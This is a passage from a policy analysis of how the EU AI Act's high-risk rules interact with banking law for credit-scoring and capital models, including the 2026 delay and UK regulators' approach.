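In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (2021), the ECB pointed out that the draft AI Act would also cover traditional methods, so a scorecard based on logistic regression would have to meet the same requirements as far more complex systems. It proposed an exemption for logistic regression, linear regression and decision trees used on their own under human supervision, provided that their effect on the assessment of the applicant was minor. The requirement of a minor effect would have limited the benefit of the exemption, because a lender's main scorecard often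 decides the outcome.

Legislators did not adopt the exemption. The ECB renews its request in the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), on a proposal to amend the Act. The new request covers linear and logistic regression and other generalised linear models. It drops the condition about minor effects and no longer mentions decision trees. The ECB argues that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how such models work, so treating them as high-risk would add cost without reducing risk.

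The argument is strong on opacity but weaker on discrimination. Anyone with access to a scorecard can see how many points an applicant loses because of a postcode, but the applicant still loses them. If the high-risk label is meant to make lenders look for unequal treatment, a transparent model makes the search easier, but lenders still need to do it.

For capital models, Recital 58 conflicts with the use test, a problem the EBA foresaw in 2023. The EBA argued that the Act should treat only the scoring of people at the point of lending as high-risk, but accepted that the Act could still affect capital models substantially, because some might read the use test as requiring a single rating for each borrower. The industry response had argued that AI in capital models has no impact on individuals' rights, but that would be true only of a model that played no part in lending.

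The EBA expected the greatest uncertainty over bias testing and human oversight, because these duties could change how a model performs as well as how a bank documents it. It wanted legislators to clarify that distinguishing between customers by credit risk, using a sound and lawful model without statistical bias, does not in itself breach fundamental rights. Yet a model can be unbiased on average and still be wrong about a particular group. Suppose it overestimates the PDs of a tenth of borrowers by 1.8 percentage points and underestimates everyone else's by 0.2. The errors cancel out across the portfolio, but some borrowers in the smaller group are refused loans they should have received.

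The EBA partly addressed this by pointing to the capital rules' plausibility requirement. If a non-financial characteristic predicts default, the bank should find out why, and might check whether a financial one predicts it equally well. This could remove some crude proxies for ethnicity or sex. But the requirement tests whether the model makes economic sense, and a bank can meet it without comparing results between groups.

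### The EBA's mapping exercise

In November 2025 the EBA published a fuller comparison of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions. The requirements fall into three groups, according to how far compliance with banking law counts towards compliance with the Act.

Banks can wholly or partly satisfy the first group of obligations by complying with banking law. A bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance is deemed to meet most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, although it must still provide for risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents under the Act. Following the same rules also satisfies the duty to monitor a system that the bank uses.

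In the second group, which includes risk management and technical documentation, a bank can combine the two sets of procedures. For example, it might keep one file on a scoring model for both authorities and add the material on applicants' rights that a file for the ECB alone would not include.

The third group includes human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity. Banking law has similar requirements, but complying with them does not formally count as complying with the Act. The requirements can also differ within the same topic. For instance, capital rules require data to represent the bank's borrowers, while the Act also requires banks to consider whether the data could lead to discrimination. Banks can reuse much of their existing evidence, but they have to show separately that it meets the Act's requirements.

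The EBA's finding of "no significant contradictions" between the legal texts means that a bank can comply with both sets of rules. It gives little indication of the cost of complying or of whether two authorities will interpret the same evidence in the same way. The EBA reached this finding before the Commission had issued its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and its interpretation does not bind the courts or the authorities that enforce the Act.

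### Who enforces the Act against banks

The Commission's 2021 proposal could have given the ECB a role in enforcing the AI Act. Under one recital, financial supervisors, "including where applicable the ECB", would be authorities for the Act, and the proposal made the conformity assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems part of the regular supervisory review. In its 2021 opinion, the ECB objected that protecting people affected by AI systems falls outside its mandate as a prudential supervisor. It asked legislators to state clearly that it would not be a market surveillance authority.

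Article 74 of the final Act makes national financial supervisors responsible by default for market surveillance of banks' high-risk AI systems. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. The authority can demand a provider's documentation and training data. A national banking supervisor must report to the ECB without delay any findings of potential interest to the ECB's own work.

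The Act makes no similar provision for the ECB to share information with market surveillance authorities. In its 2026 opinion, the ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to do so. It also noted that the duty to report to it covers only banking supervisors, so it might receive no reports from a country that gives market surveillance to a different regulator.

This weakens the relief that banks get under the first group of duties. The Act treats a bank that follows banking law as compliant, but the ECB points out that prudential supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the Act. If an ECB team examining a capital model noticed that the model produced unusually harsh results for one group of applicants, the team might have no clear legal way to pass the finding to the responsible authority.

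Before the Act was final, *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk. In 2025, the EBA said that authorities could manage the overlap by cooperating, and it saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses one boosted-tree model both to approve loans and to calculate capital. The market surveillance authority concludes that the postcode variable disadvantages an ethnic group and tells the bank to remove it. Removing it significantly changes how the model ranks borrowers, so the bank needs the ECB's permission to use the new version for capital. Until the bank gets permission, it must lend with one version, calculate capital with the other, and justify the difference under the use test.

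Nothing in this example makes compliance impossible, which supports the EBA's view that the laws do not contradict each other. Early contact between the authorities would also shorten the delay. "Chaos" therefore seems too strong a word. However, the ECB is less confident than the EBA that cooperation is enough. It concedes that even a proper exchange of information would not fully remove the root cause of potentially conflicting requirements. It also expects the two authorities to assess each model at different times, so a bank could get a capital model approved and later have to rebuild it to comply with the Act.

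## 2026: the EU delay, the UK response and banks active in both

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), published on 24 July 2026, gave lenders 16 more months to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring, moving the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The technical standards that would help providers comply and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were both late. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot.

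The delay covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties that apply to them. The right to an explanation under Article 86 is in a different part and formally took effect in August 2026. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. A rejected applicant therefore probably can't use the right before December 2027.

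### Models already in use

If a bank puts a scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. A bank could launch a boosted-tree model in November 2027, leave the design unchanged, and reject an applicant in 2030 without ever having assessed the model under the Act. The exemption covers the system's users as well as its provider, so the applicant would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. They would still have their rights under data protection and equality law.

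When a vendor sells the same system to several banks, the date of the first sale determines whether the high-risk duties apply. A vendor that supplied one bank in 2027 could sell the same design to another in 2029, and the duties would apply to neither sale. These rules spare banks from changing models that already work, but they also give banks a reason to launch models before the deadline and then avoid improving them.

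The amendment helps applicants in one respect by letting deployers use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under the same strict conditions as providers. A bank that buys a model can now test it for unequal treatment itself, but is not obliged to.

### What counts as credit scoring

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to tell which AI systems are high-risk. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purposes the provider intends, and it stays the same even if a loan officer reviews every score.

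| Purpose of the system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for consumer credit, mortgages or higher card limits | Yes |
| Producing credit-agency scores that lenders use | Yes |
| Setting interest rates | No, if separate from the scoring system |
| Valuing collateral | No, if it assesses only the asset |
| Monitoring borrowers after the bank has granted the loan | No, if solely for internal prudential purposes |
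| Calculating capital under the IRB approach | No, unless the same system also scores applicants |
| Scoring people for travel loans or premium credit cards | No, if it covers only such "non-essential" products |

Excluding travel loans may have little effect. A bank that offers unsecured loans of 10,000 euros would probably use the same model whether the loan is for a holiday or a new boiler, and a model that covers both is high-risk.

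Excluding stand-alone pricing matters more, because the racial gap in mortgage rates described earlier is a harm caused by pricing. An interest rate high enough to put an applicant off also has much the same effect as a rejection. A bank might still struggle to keep its pricing tool outside the Act, because the draft treats components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

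### One system or two

The draft partly resolves the conflict between the use test and Recital 58's exclusion of capital models. A system that only calculates capital is not high-risk, and the use test alone does not make it so. A system that also scores applicants is high-risk, whatever its main purpose. If a bank uses separate systems, with one feeding into the other, and the scoring system differs from the capital model in some respects, only the scoring system is high-risk.

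It can be hard to decide whether a bank has one system or two. Suppose the capital model gives an applicant a 4% probability of default. A second model adds recent current-account data and raises the figure to 5.3%, which is above the bank's 5% cut-off, so the bank rejects the applicant. Under the passage on capital models, only the second model is high-risk. Under the general rule on components, the two could count as one system, because the 4% influenced the result. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment. The bank would have to persuade its prudential supervisor that the capital rating matters to lending decisions, and persuade the market surveillance authority that the capital model is separate from those decisions.

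Even if the bank won the second argument, it would probably have to examine the capital rating as an input to the scoring model. If the capital model gave lower ratings to certain postcodes, the final scores would reflect that.

Approval dates could also determine whether the Act applies to a model. Under the draft, if a bank installs a change to an approved capital model outside live use, the change does not count as put into service until the supervisor approves it. If a euro-area bank finished redesigning a model for both lending and capital in mid-2027, but the ECB approved it only in January 2028, the new version would miss the December deadline and be subject to the full duties.

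### The dispute over logistic regression

Lenders still can't be sure whether the Act covers ordinary scorecards. The ECB asked for an exemption in March 2026, but the amending regulation changed neither the definition of an AI system nor the list of high-risk uses. The draft's section on credit scoring does not distinguish between techniques.

The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI mention logistic regression as falling outside the definition, but in a passage on mathematical optimisation. Lenders can read the passage as an exemption for scorecards. On a narrower reading, it exempts regression only as a computational tool, not as a model that predicts whether a person will repay. The ECB's request suggests that it did not consider the broader reading safe, since it would otherwise have had little reason to ask.

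The Commission does not appear to have adopted final classification guidelines by early December 2026. A lender that relies on a favourable passage in the draft is taking a risk, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

### The UK keeps its approach

In January 2026, ministers asked the PRA for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. The same year, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

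Breeden and Woods replied to ministers on 1 April. They intended to build on SS1/23 during 2026, using good practice that supervisors had seen at banks, and to make AI a topic in supervisory meetings. They would also keep reviewing whether the technology-neutral approach needed further "guardrails". The PRA had already discussed explainability, overfitting and independent validation with chief risk officers in October 2025. The deputy governors gave no date for new expectations, and the revision of SS1/23 that April did not change its existing expectations on AI.

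The MPs wanted AI-specific stress tests. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee their services directly. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the "wait and see" charge. She wrote that the Bank was developing AI scenarios to inform its stress tests, but that the Treasury had not yet designated any provider. Her letter shows that the Bank is studying AI closely, but little of the work it describes changes what a bank must do for a loan applicant.

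Most of the practical guidance came from the FCA, which the MPs had asked to publish guidance by the end of the year. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July, made seven recommendations but left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI testing schemes.

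The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples because supervisors will look more closely. The FCA also warned against relying too much on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The examples give rejected applicants no new rights, but a lender that ignores the examples will find it harder to argue that it didn't know what the Duty required.

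On 26 October the Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. The share of respondents using AI was 86%, up from 58% in the 2022 survey and 75% in the 2024 one, but the regulators warned against comparing the surveys directly. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. No more than 9% used or planned to use them for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes.

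In the full survey, 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. That gap is awkward for a regime that relies on firms to check their own models. But the survey also included insurers and investment firms and covered every kind of AI, so it is weak evidence of how well banks monitor credit scoring.

### A model built in London for Dublin

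Suppose a UK group builds a boosted-tree model in London. The group's UK bank and Irish subsidiary both use the model to approve personal loans and calculate capital.

The AI Act does not cover the UK bank's use of the model, because the bank is outside the EU and scores people only in the UK. The Irish bank is a deployer under the Act. Which company is the provider depends on how the group supplies the model. If the London parent supplies the finished system under its own name, the parent is the provider and must appoint a representative in the EU. If the Irish bank commissions the model and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

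The advantage of making the Irish bank the provider is that its compliance with EU governance rules would satisfy most of the Act's quality management requirement. A London parent is not subject to those rules and probably could not rely on them. But the Irish bank would have to answer for a model its own staff did not build. It would probably also be required to have a written agreement with London on information and technical access, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaching that requirement.

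| | UK bank | Irish subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | SS1/23 | SS1/23 through the UK group, plus European supervisors' expectations |
| Approval of the model for capital | PRA | ECB, or the Central Bank of Ireland for a smaller bank |
| AI Act | Does not apply | Duties from December 2027, unless the model was already in use |
| Other protection for applicants | Consumer Duty, Equality Act, UK data protection law | EU data protection law, Irish equality and consumer law |

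The PRA also supervises the whole group's capital, so the group would probably need the PRA's permission to use the model for the Irish loans too. The UK and the EU have no joint approval process.

If the group retrains the model and the new version raises every PD by a fifth, a borrower's PD of 3% becomes 3.6%, and the capital for a 10,000-euro loan rises from 502 to 514 euros. At a 5% cut-off, both banks start rejecting applicants whose old PD was between about 4.2% and 5%.

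Under SS1/23, the group should test the new version in both countries before relying on it. The PRA's numerical thresholds for approving changes to capital models would not cover this change, because they apply to cuts in risk-weighted exposures. Supervisors could still consider it material on other grounds, such as a significant shift in how exposures are spread across rating grades.

Under the AI Act, the Irish bank would need no new conformity assessment if the provider had planned for this kind of retraining in the original assessment. If the model was in use before December 2027, the bank must instead ask whether the model's design has changed significantly. The Commission's draft refers banks to the definition of a material change in the capital rules, which would save them from applying two unrelated tests. But that definition is meant to protect the capital calculation. The retrained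 model turns away more people without making the bank any less safe, so it might remain outside the Act.

### EU banks in the UK and UK lenders with EU customers

The rules for a French bank lending in the UK depend heavily on whether it uses a branch or a subsidiary. A London branch is legally part of the French bank. SS1/23 does not cover it, and the French bank's supervisor approves the capital model. But the AI Act applies to deployers established in the EU and contains no general exception for customers abroad, so it probably covers the branch's scoring of people in London.

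A subsidiary in London is a separate UK company. The Act would not normally cover its scoring of UK applicants, but SS1/23 would apply if the subsidiary had permission to use an internal model. UK conduct, equality and data protection rules protect applicants in either case.

The branch's customers may not get all of the Act's protections. Article 2, which sets out whom the Act covers, lists affected people only if they are in the EU. So the French bank might have to assess its model for bias before scoring a Londoner, but not have to give that person an explanation under Article 86.

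Article 2 covers a UK lender if its system's output "is used in the Union". A lender that sends scores to a partner in Madrid is clearly covered. A lender that scores a Madrid resident and makes the decision in London seems to be covered too, because the score determines whether someone in the EU gets a loan, and the Act exists to protect such people. The lender could argue that it used the output only in the UK. The courts have not had to decide, as the duties do not yet apply.

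Such cases should become rarer from January 2027, when EU banking law will generally require a non-EU bank to open a branch in a member state before lending there, unless the customer approached the bank first.

### One standard or separate models

A single model for both countries can learn from more data and needs only one development team. But the UK and Ireland have different credit records, and capital rules require data that represent each bank's borrowers. If Irish loans made up a small share of the data, the model could perform well overall but still predict poorly for Irish applicants. Each change would also have to wait for the slower supervisor, or the group would be running two versions anyway.

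For most groups, separate models built to one standard look like the better choice. The London team could use the same tests, documentation and bias checks for both models, and fit each to its own country. The UK bank would do some work that no UK rule specifically requires, but it could use the bias checks as evidence under the Consumer Duty and the Equality Act. The steps needed only under the AI Act, such as registration in the EU database, could stay in Ireland. A very small subsidiary might have to adapt the UK model instead. With 3,000 borrowers and a 3% default rate, it would have only about 90 defaults a year to build its own model from.

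There is little evidence on the costs. In the amending regulation, legislators wrote that delays to standards and national authorities had already made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and that keeping the 2026 date could raise costs significantly. They gave no figure for banks. The existing work on SS1/23 and the need for separate capital approvals are documented, but their combined cost is not. No lender has yet had to comply with the Act's credit-scoring duties, so their cost can only be predicted, and nobody has measured how many wrongful rejections the Act will prevent. The ECB's warning that a bank might have to rebuild a model its supervisor has already approved is also a prediction.
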